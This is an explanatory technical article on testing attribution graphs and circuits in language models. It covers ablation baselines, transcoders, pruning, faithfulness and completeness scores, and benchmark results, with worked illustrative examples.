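# Sufficiency, Necessity and Completeness Tests for Attribution Graphs

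## Circuits, ablation and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The usual explanation is a circuit, which is a subgraph of the model's computation that researchers propose to explain one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. They test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing the values of chosen components during a run of the model so that these components no longer carry their information about the prompt. A circuit is sufficient for the behaviour if the model still produces it when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is necessary if ablating only the circuit destroys the behaviour.

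An attribution graph is a more recent kind of circuit diagram. It covers one prediction on one prompt, and most of its nodes are small learned features instead of the large components in earlier circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the method its present form and introduced an algorithm that prunes the graph to a readable size. Researchers usually judge these graphs by scores computed from the edges. When they do experiment on the model, they tend to perturb a few features at a time rather than ablate everything outside the graph.

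### A transformer as a computation graph

A transformer language model reads a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a possible continuation. Each input token enters as a vector, its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates that vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), write one layer as two additions:

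middle vector = incoming vector + sum of the outputs of the attention heads

outgoing vector = middle vector + MLP(middle vector)

An attention head moves information between token positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, and these weights form its attention pattern. It then applies a linear function to the vector at each of those positions and adds up the results, scaled by the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) passes the vector at each position separately through a layer of nonlinear units called neurons. Heads and MLPs only add to the running vector, called the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus every output so far. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position, and a matrix called the unembedding converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits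 into probabilities.

The residual stream is a sum, so each earlier component's output is a separate term in the input to later components. We can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, heads, MLPs and logits, with an edge from each component to every later one that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the early circuit work, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), so its graph is very dense.

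### The logit difference

Testing a circuit requires a numerical measure of the behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object. The most plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, which appears twice in the prompt. The logit difference measures this behaviour as the model's score (logit) for the correct token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John".

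A difference between logits corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this type. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other continuations are possible. The logit difference ignores those continuations. It measures the model's preference between the two names, not whether a name should come next, so a component that raises both names' logits equally does not change it. Using this measure therefore means deciding in advance which part of the computation to explain.

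### Circuits and ablation

Wang and colleagues treat the whole model as a graph M and a circuit C as a subgraph of it. To make the circuit into something one can run, they ablate every node of M that lies outside C and read off the logits. Everything outside the circuit is its complement. Their own circuit has 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, it makes up 1.1% of the total. The main groups carry out a short procedure:

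1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. A second group uses this signal to steer the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Ablation needs a replacement value, the ablation baseline. Zero is the simplest, but the objection is that it is arbitrary. Later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes along with the information. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average erases whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant, so choosing a baseline involves judging which information belongs to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts built from the same templates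 as their test prompts but with three unrelated names, because a name occurs twice in every test prompt and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. They averaged over each template separately so that each position kept its grammatical role.

In patching, the experimenter runs the model on one text, replaces a component's output with its output from a second text, and records how much the logit difference changes. In path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, the inserted value affects the model only along selected paths. They sent it from each head straight to the logits, bypassing all other heads. Patching three heads in the late layers lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching two others raised it, so those two normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. This experiment measures a component's direct effect, whereas its total effect also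 includes its influence through intermediate components. The distinction also applies to attribution graphs, whose edges are direct effects.

Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, so the 26 heads in their circuit ran with every MLP in the model still in place. The circuit is therefore an account of the heads only. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm in their initial checks, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task.

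### Transcoders

MLPs are hard to analyze partly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few active features, give more interpretable units, but they describe the model's state at one point and don't simplify the MLP computation between two such points. This matters for tracing a circuit because, as Dunefsky and colleagues show, the effect of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it depends on a derivative through all the neurons in between, and that derivative changes with every input.

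A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation instead. It is a wide, sparse network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

output = D z + c

In these formulas, x is the input to the MLP and z is the list of feature activations, most of which are zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The training loss is the squared distance to the true MLP output plus a penalty on the size of the activations. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable, so transcoder features seem to be no harder to interpret.

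The benefit is a simple formula for how one feature affects another. When two features are at the same token position, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one through the residual stream is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, while the dot product is fixed once training ends. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) obtained a linear graph in a similar way, using sparse autoencoders and transcoders together.

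Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and for each later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is then a sum over all features at layer ℓ or before:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over k ≤ ℓ

where a(k) holds the feature activations at layer k. This shortens the paths in a graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the CLT collapsed them all into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model really does amplify the signal step by step, the CLT has put a different mechanism in its place. Ameisen and colleagues name this risk themselves. CLTs also cost more to train and run, and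 per-layer transcoders remain in use: Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, worked with them on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Replacement models

The replacement model swaps every MLP for its transcoder reconstruction and computes attention as before. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The resulting replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the test prompts, which included only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Each layer's errors feed into the next and can compound.

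Half is too little for explaining a given prediction, so for each prompt they build a local replacement model. It differs from the original model in three ways:

- The CLT stands in for the MLP layers.
- The attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps are constants, copied from the original model's run on that prompt.
- At each layer and token position, a correction term supplies the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction.

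With these in place, the local replacement model reproduces the original logits exactly. This agreement is guaranteed by construction and would hold even for a badly trained transcoder, with larger corrections, so it is not evidence that the features account for the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the arrangement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere, and ablation moves the model away from that point.

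### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a picture of the local replacement model on its prompt. It has four types of node:

- **Token nodes** stand for the embeddings of the prompt tokens.
- **Feature nodes** stand for transcoder features, one for each position at which a feature is active.
- **Error nodes** stand for the correction terms, the portion of an MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so no path leads back through them to the prompt.
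- **Logit nodes** stand for the candidate next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is a linear weight, fixed for this prompt. The weight adds up all linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, including routes through attention heads with their patterns held constant. Token and error nodes have no activation to multiply by, and their own vectors take its place. Since the transcoders have absorbed the nonlinearity of the MLPs and the other nonlinearities are frozen, the edges into a feature sum to its input before the activation function, apart from constant bias terms. Hanna and Ameisen describe the computation: one backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources at once,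 and a whole graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two. They limit it to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

The user also chooses which outputs to trace back from. The default is the most likely next tokens, but the open-source library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) can also start from the difference between two logits, so that the graph and the experiment with Mary and John use the same measure.

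In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the letters D, A and G in their proper places, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" hardly appears. They think this is probably because it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the graph treats as given. The graph shows what a head carried from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. The second step of the circuit for Mary and John works by changing where later heads attend, so an attribution graph for that prompt could show "Mary" arriving at the final position without showing why "John" did not.

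### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues ranks nodes by their direct and indirect influence on the logits.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the weights into each node by their total, so that its inputs sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
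3. Compute B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Average the rows of B that belong to logit nodes, weighting each by its token's probability. The result is one influence value per node.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together make up about 80% of the total.
6. On the graph that remains, compute A and the influence values again. Score each edge by its entry in A times the influence of its target (for a logit node, its probability), and keep the top edges that make up about 98% of the total score.

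Each entry of A² sums the products of the edge weights along all two-edge paths between two nodes, and A³ does the same for three-edge paths. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models, uses the same closed form on the condition that the norm of A is below 1. An attribution graph doesn't need this condition because all its edges run forward through the model, so no path returns to its start and the series ends after finitely many terms.

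A made-up graph illustrates the arithmetic. Its five nodes are a token x, an error node e, two features f and g, and a single logit y.

| Node | Edge weights into it | Shares after step 2 | Influence on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | none | 0.825 |
| e | none | none | 0.175 |
| f | 4 from x, 1 from e | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.875 |
| g | 3 from f, −1 from x | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 |
| y | 2 from f, 2 from g | 0.5 and 0.5 | (target) |

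The influence of f, for instance, is 0.5 through the direct edge plus 0.75 × 0.5 through g. The four influences sum to 2.375. Together f and x account for 72% of that, and adding g raises the share to 93%, so the smallest set that reaches 80% is f, x and g, which excludes the error node.

The edge from x to g is negative, meaning that the token suppresses g, but step 1 treats it the same as a positive edge of the same size. After e is removed, step 6 normalises again, so x appears to supply all of f's input, although it supplied only four fifths of the absolute weight.

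The default thresholds typically reduce the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, depending on prompt length. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while leaving a graph that people can read. The graph's size depends heavily on the node threshold. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

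Ameisen and colleagues also describe the default pruning as losing only 20% of the behaviour explained. That 20% is a share of influence, a sum over paths in a matrix of absolute values. It does not imply that a model with only the surviving nodes active would retain 80% of its logit difference, or any other particular amount. A feature activates only when its summed input passes a threshold, and many small inputs, each negligible in the ranking, may together determine whether it does.

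Researchers usually reduce the pruned graph further by hand. They pick out the nodes that seem to matter, merge similar features into groups and draw a diagram with perhaps a dozen boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient, because they often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that only register that the prompt is a sum. Skipping the test is reasonable for an illustration, but less so for the pruned graph beneath it, which an algorithm selected for its influence on the output and which researchers offer as an explanation of why the model produced a token. Wang and colleagues also offered their 26 heads as an explanation, and they tested them. Researchers can test a pruned attribution graph in the same way. To test sufficiency, they can keep the graph's features, ablate everything else, including the error nodes, and check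 whether the right token keeps its lead over the wrong one. To test necessity, they can ablate the graph, leave everything else running and check whether the lead disappears.

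## Sufficiency: does the circuit work alone?

Expressing a circuit's sufficiency as a number takes several decisions, and the same circuit can look excellent or poor depending on how they go.

### The 87% result

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to test their circuit for the prompts about Mary and John. They kept each of the 26 heads only at the token positions where it belongs to the circuit and ablated all other head outputs. Everything apart from the heads ran as usual.

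The full model's average logit difference was 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, or about 3.10, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. On a single prompt, a logit difference of 3.10 makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, while a difference of 3.56 makes it about 35 times as probable.

This is a strong result for 1.1% of the pairs of heads and positions, but it was measured with only one kind of ablation. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) found that well-known circuits, including this one, performed close to chance when everything outside the circuit was set to zero.

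### The faithfulness score

A model with every component ablated may still slightly prefer one name, perhaps because that name is more common. Dividing 3.10 by 3.56 gives the circuit credit for any such preference. The usual score subtracts it first:

faithfulness score = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this form in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because it gives 0 and 1 a meaning. A circuit scores 0 if its logit difference equals the fully ablated model's, and 1 if it equals the full model's. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0, the fully ablated model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 3.5, the score is (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.857. Without subtracting the ablated model's logit difference, it would be 3.5 / 4.0 = 0.875.

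The two numbers are close here only because 0.5 is small. The fully ablated value can be much further from zero when the ablation baseline comes from another prompt, as it does for Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They pair each prompt with a corrupted version and ablate edges instead of whole components. Each component v then receives

input to v = sum of z(u) over edges u→v in the circuit + sum of z′(u) over edges u→v outside it

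where z(u) is the output of component u in the current run and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit contains no edges, the model computes exactly what it would compute on the corrupted prompt, so one ordinary run on that prompt supplies the "everything ablated" term.

In the task with Mary and John, the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name. This leaves the two original names about equally likely, so the model's preference on the corrupted prompt is near zero. For subject–verb agreement, "The keys on the cabinet" becomes "The key on the cabinet", and the model now prefers the verb that is wrong for the original prompt. If the model's preference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a circuit with no preference scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the circuit recovers half of the model's preference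 on one task and none of it on another, so comparing scores across tasks requires the raw values too.

### Scores outside the range from 0 to 1

The formula does not limit the score to between 0 and 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences with a temporary ambiguity. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the subject of a new clause. A comma as the next token suggests the first reading, and "was" suggests the second. Hanna and Mueller built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70m, a small language model, and set all other features to zero except those in the embedding and the first layer, most of which only detect a particular word.

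Their circuit for this type of sentence had 65 features and a faithfulness score of 3.48. A circuit of 155 features for another type ("The guitarist knew the song") scored 0.20, meaning it recovered only a fifth of the effect. Hanna and Mueller think the first score is likely so high because the circuit lacks many important features that push the other way.

As a made-up example, suppose that contributions to the logit difference are additive and that the fully ablated model has a logit difference of 0.

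| | Features for the answer | Features against it | Logit difference | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +9 | −7 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Circuit lacking mostly opposition | +8 | −1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Circuit lacking much of both | +4 | −2 | 2 | 1.0 |

The full model's preference is the small amount left after two large opposing sums mostly cancel. A circuit that keeps most of one sum and little of the other has a stronger preference than the full model. When Hanna and Mueller included weaker features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, which fits this explanation. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features, too many for them to interpret by hand.

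The last row of the table is more worrying because the circuit gets a perfect score despite having lost more than half of the computation on each side. Something similar happened with the circuit for Mary and John. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller version without the heads that lower the right name's logit or the backup heads, which take over when the main copying heads fail. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. Judged by this measure alone, the less complete explanation was at least as good, which is why they added the criteria of subset completeness and minimality.

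### Averages and single prompts

Errors can also cancel between prompts. Suppose the full model gives 4 on each of two prompts, the circuit gives 6 and 2, and the fully ablated model gives 0. The full model and the circuit both average 4, so the ratio of the averages is 1.0, even though the circuit is off by half on each prompt. Wang and colleagues' measure has this weakness because they average before they compare. Hanna and Mueller average the scores of the individual prompts, but the errors still cancel here because the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, which also average to 1.0. Taking the absolute error on each prompt before averaging prevents the cancellation and gives an error of 0.5.

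When the full model and the fully ablated model nearly agree on a single prompt, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny discrepancy produces a huge score. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report a subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small whose score was 0.27 away from 1 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 away with a larger circuit. Such extremes mostly occurred where the denominator was near zero, and the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the extreme scores largely harmless and warn against using the score to compare circuits across prompts.

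That is somewhat reassuring for a circuit meant to cover a whole task, but an attribution graph covers one prompt, so its score can't be averaged across prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for circuits behind single answers and gave three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measured the probability that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right option minus the average probability for the wrong ones, and used a corrupted version of the question as the ablation baseline.

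| Question | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit alone | Faithfulness score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

The first three columns are rounded, so scores calculated from them will only roughly match those in the table. On question 2, the model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one. The score's numerator and denominator are both negative, so a circuit that does worse than the model scores above 1.

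The last column is Wu and Barez's replacement:

bounded score = 1 − min(|full model − circuit alone| / |full model − everything ablated|, 1)

This score treats overshooting and undershooting alike and stays between 0 and 1, but it gives 0 to very different failures. On question 1, the circuit mildly favours the right option where the model mildly disfavours it. On question 3, the circuit loses a preference that was nearly certain in the model. For a single prompt, it seems best to report the three raw values next to any score.

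### Logit difference or the whole output

All the scores so far compare the right answer with chosen wrong ones. The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t

Here p is the full model's distribution and q is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and has no upper limit. Researchers don't have to choose a wrong answer to compute it, so they can use it for any task.

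The two measures can rank circuits in opposite orders. In the next table, the full model's probabilities are estimated from Wang and colleagues' averages. The two circuits are invented, and in both, the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

| | "Mary" | "John" | All other tokens | Logit difference | KL from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.49 | 0.014 | 0.496 | 3.56 | 0 |
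| Circuit A | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.897 | 3.56 | 0.51 |
| Circuit B | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.59 | 0.07 |

Circuit A perfectly preserves the model's preference between the names but has lost most of its tendency to predict a name at all. Circuit B's overall output is far closer to the full model's, but it has lost more than half of the logit difference. A good logit difference supports the claim that the circuit explains why the model chose "Mary" over "John", while a low KL divergence supports the broader claim that it explains the model's prediction at this position. An attribution graph traced from the difference between two logits is meant to explain the choice between those two tokens, and one traced from all the likely next tokens comes closer to explaining the whole prediction.

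Yu and colleagues object to both measures. They consider KL over the whole vocabulary unfair because a circuit for one task need not reproduce the model's unrelated abilities. They also argue that outliers can distort averages of raw logit differences, and that these averages don't reflect how people use a language model. They propose task accuracy instead, which is easy to interpret but coarse, since a circuit that ranks the right answer first by a small margin scores the same as one that does so by a large margin. A circuit can also gain accuracy by being right where the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by comparing the circuit's answer with the model's, so a good circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

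KL divergence can also become infinite when rounding turns tiny probabilities into exact zeros, as Wu and colleagues found in Pythia-160M. The terminology adds to the confusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls the KL divergence "faithfulness" and the circuit's accuracy "sufficiency", and reports them separately.

The choice of measure can affect which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They scored each circuit by KL on one set of prompts, then checked on other prompts how often it gave the model's own answer (or, for a task about years, a valid one). For circuits from four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better KL score in a pair did worse on the second check 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, depending on the method. Such reversals also occurred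 with differences in logits and in probabilities, so switching to either measure does not remove the problem.

Some of these reversals are minor. Two circuits can differ in KL without differing in their top answer, and each set had only 100 prompts, so nearly equal circuits may switch ranks by chance. When Geng and colleagues made variants of published circuits by swapping components in and out, reversals were rarer, at 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs. In the reversed pairs, the circuit with the better KL agreed with the model less often, by 1 to 4 percentage points on average. A small difference in sufficiency scores is therefore a weak reason to prefer one circuit to another.

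### Faithfulness and overlap with a known circuit

Researchers can also judge a circuit by comparing it with one already worked out by hand. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue against relying on this comparison, and their argument arose from a method for finding circuits automatically.

The direct way to find a circuit is to ablate each edge in turn and see how much the behaviour changes, but even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once from gradients:

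score of edge u→v = (z′(u) − z(u)) · gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the clean and the corrupted value. If the loss is flat at the clean value, the edge gets a score near zero even if ablating it would raise the loss substantially. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings, and found that five were enough. They call this EAP-IG, after integrated gradients. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't, because the unablated model's divergence from itself is zero and so is the gradient of that divergence.

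EAP had looked successful because its circuits shared most of their components with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits on their own, aiming for ones that kept 1% to 2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Leaving out a single edge can disable a circuit while barely changing its overlap score.

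They found the same gap when they ran circuits on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (for example, diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit). The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, while the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on categories. Node overlap is the same in both directions, so it does not capture this difference.

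Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness was 0.86. Most of that correlation comes from pairs that share almost everything or almost nothing, and overlap predicts little for the pairs in between. Measuring overlap also requires a correct reference circuit. Most attribution graphs have no reference, so the available test is to run the circuit.

On the category task, Hanna and colleagues used EAP-IG with KL to find a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits built from each edge's exact effect did not reach full faithfulness. But they suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored so well because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

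### From one score to a curve

A single faithfulness score also depends on the size of the circuit. Researchers rank the edges and keep those above a cutoff, and keeping more edges usually gives a better score. The pruning threshold of an attribution graph raises the same issue. Mueller and colleagues therefore score each ranking method over a range of circuit sizes. They build circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, compute the faithfulness score f of each, and plot f against the proportion of edges k.

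They take two numbers from this curve because they think researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers want to find the components that help the model perform well, while others want every component that matters, including those that hurt performance.

- **Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve, ∫ f dk from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
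- **Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, ∫ |1 − f| dk from 0 to 1. The ideal value is 0.

If f were 1.5 at nearly every size, CPR would be about 1.5, which is excellent, and CMD would be about 0.5, which is poor. CMD is the relevant metric for explaining what a model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, reports CMD when it tests a newer attribution method on the benchmark.

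Both areas need careful interpretation. Mueller and colleagues join the measured points with straight lines, so a method that recovers nothing until the circuit is the whole model still gets a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The areas also weight all values of k equally, so half the weight falls on circuits with more than 50% of the edges. A method that recovered nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.08, which looks good even though every circuit small enough to study failed.

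The benchmark covers four language models and four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD was 0.00 on the Mary and John task and on arithmetic, but 0.18 on the harder science questions. Circuits built from whole nodes did poorly, since including a node includes all its outgoing edges. Measuring each edge's effect by ablating it did not always beat estimating the effect from gradients. On the Mary and John task, ablation had the best CMD in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but a much worse 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples. They also point out that the effects of ablating single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many at once, which is a concern for any method that ranks edges one by one.

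*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark. The team with the strongest CMD results discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. A different team, which averaged the scores of several methods, had the strongest CPR results. In the same tables, one version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the names task in Gemma-2. One set of circuits cannot produce both numbers, because f is at most 1 + |1 − f|, so CPR is at most 1 + CMD. Presumably the circuits scored for CPR keep only the most helpful edges, and those scored for CMD keep the edges with the largest effects in either direction. Circuits with a CPR of 3.20 give the right name a much larger advantage than the full model does, so they are poor accounts of how the model produces its own, smaller advantage.

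Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the true edges above the others. A perfect score was 1. The version of EAP-IG with the best average results on the language models scored 0.71, and plain EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78. Exact ablation of single edges scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random rankings. This is only one model, but it suggests that a method can be good at finding circuits that match a model's behaviour without being the best at finding the edges the model uses.

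## Necessity and the several meanings of completeness

A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on its own may be only one of several routes to that behaviour. To find out, researchers reverse the experiment: they ablate the circuit, leave its complement running and measure how much of the behaviour survives. If none does, the circuit is necessary. The usual measure applies the faithfulness formula to the complement:

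complement score = (complement alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

The ideal value is 0, meaning that the model without the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated. Many papers call this number "completeness", on the reasoning that a circuit must contain everything important if the model can't do the task without it. The word also refers to Wang and colleagues' subset completeness, a stricter criterion, and to the graph completeness score of an attribution graph, an unrelated measure that involves no ablation.

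### Three systems with two parts

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B. Its measured behaviour is 1 when both parts run and 0 when neither does. The proposed circuit is A, so the complement is B.

| How the parts combine | Faithfulness score (A alone) | Complement score (B alone) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either part is enough | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND: both parts are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: each part contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

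In the OR system, A is sufficient but not necessary, and only the complement score shows that B is sufficient too. In the AND system, the complement score is a perfect 0 even though the circuit does nothing on its own. Any single indispensable part gets the same score. Wang and colleagues found that ablating only the first MLP of GPT-2 small made the logit difference on the Mary and John task negative. A "circuit" made of that MLP alone would therefore look necessary but explain almost nothing.

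The totals in the last column follow a general rule. Write F(S) for the logit difference when only the components in S run, M for the full model, C for the circuit, C̄ for its complement and ∅ for no components. The interaction between the circuit and its complement is

I = F(M) − F(C) − F(C̄) + F(∅)

Adding the two scores gives

faithfulness score + complement score = (F(C) + F(C̄) − 2F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)) = 1 − I / (F(M) − F(∅))

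Effects are additive when the circuit contributes the same amount whether or not the complement is running. Then I is 0 and the scores add to 1. Under redundancy, the two halves together achieve less than the sum of what each achieves alone, so I is negative and the total exceeds 1. If the halves depend on each other, I is positive and the total falls below 1. (All this assumes that the full model does better than the fully ablated one.)

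If effects are additive, the complement score is 1 minus the faithfulness score and adds no information. It is useful only when the circuit and its complement interact. Even then, I is a net figure, so the two scores can still sum to 1 when a circuit is redundant with part of its complement and dependent on the rest.

A complement score below 0 is not better than a score of 0. In the earlier made-up example, the circuit lacked most of the features working against the answer, and its faithfulness score was 3.5. Because the effects were additive, the complement scores −2.5. This score is negative because the complement consists mainly of the opposing features that the circuit lacked.

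Something close to the AND case occurs in practice. Yu and colleagues tested a circuit for the Mary and John task found by ACDC, an automatic search that tests a model's edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. With the removed edges set to zero, the circuit chose the right name 51.6% of the time and its complement 50.6%, where chance is 50%. Yu and colleagues' own method trains a mask over weights and edges, with one training term that pushes the complement toward guessing evenly. Its circuit reached 100% accuracy and its complement 49.2%. The two complements have similar accuracy even though only the second circuit performs the task, so a complement score should be reported with a faithfulness score.

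### Backup heads and subset completeness

Wang and colleagues found several heads of each type, which suggested that the model has redundant parts. To check that they had not missed any, they ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The two heads that normally lower the right name's logit also lowered it less, and one of them even began to raise it.

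Wang and colleagues added eight of the replacements to their circuit as backup name movers, using a 2% cutoff that they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others attend to both names equally or mainly to the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not establish the cause.

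A circuit without these heads can pass the sufficiency test, since the name movers do the work as long as they are running. Subset completeness is meant to catch the omission. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.

Two choices of K reproduce the simpler tests. If K is empty, the score is the gap between the circuit and the full model, which measures sufficiency. If K is the whole circuit, the score is the gap between the fully ablated model and the complement, which is the absolute value of the complement score's numerator. Subset completeness therefore covers both sufficiency and necessity, as well as every choice of K between the empty set and the whole circuit. Circuit A fails it in the OR system when K is A, in the AND system when K is empty, and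 in the Sum system for both choices.

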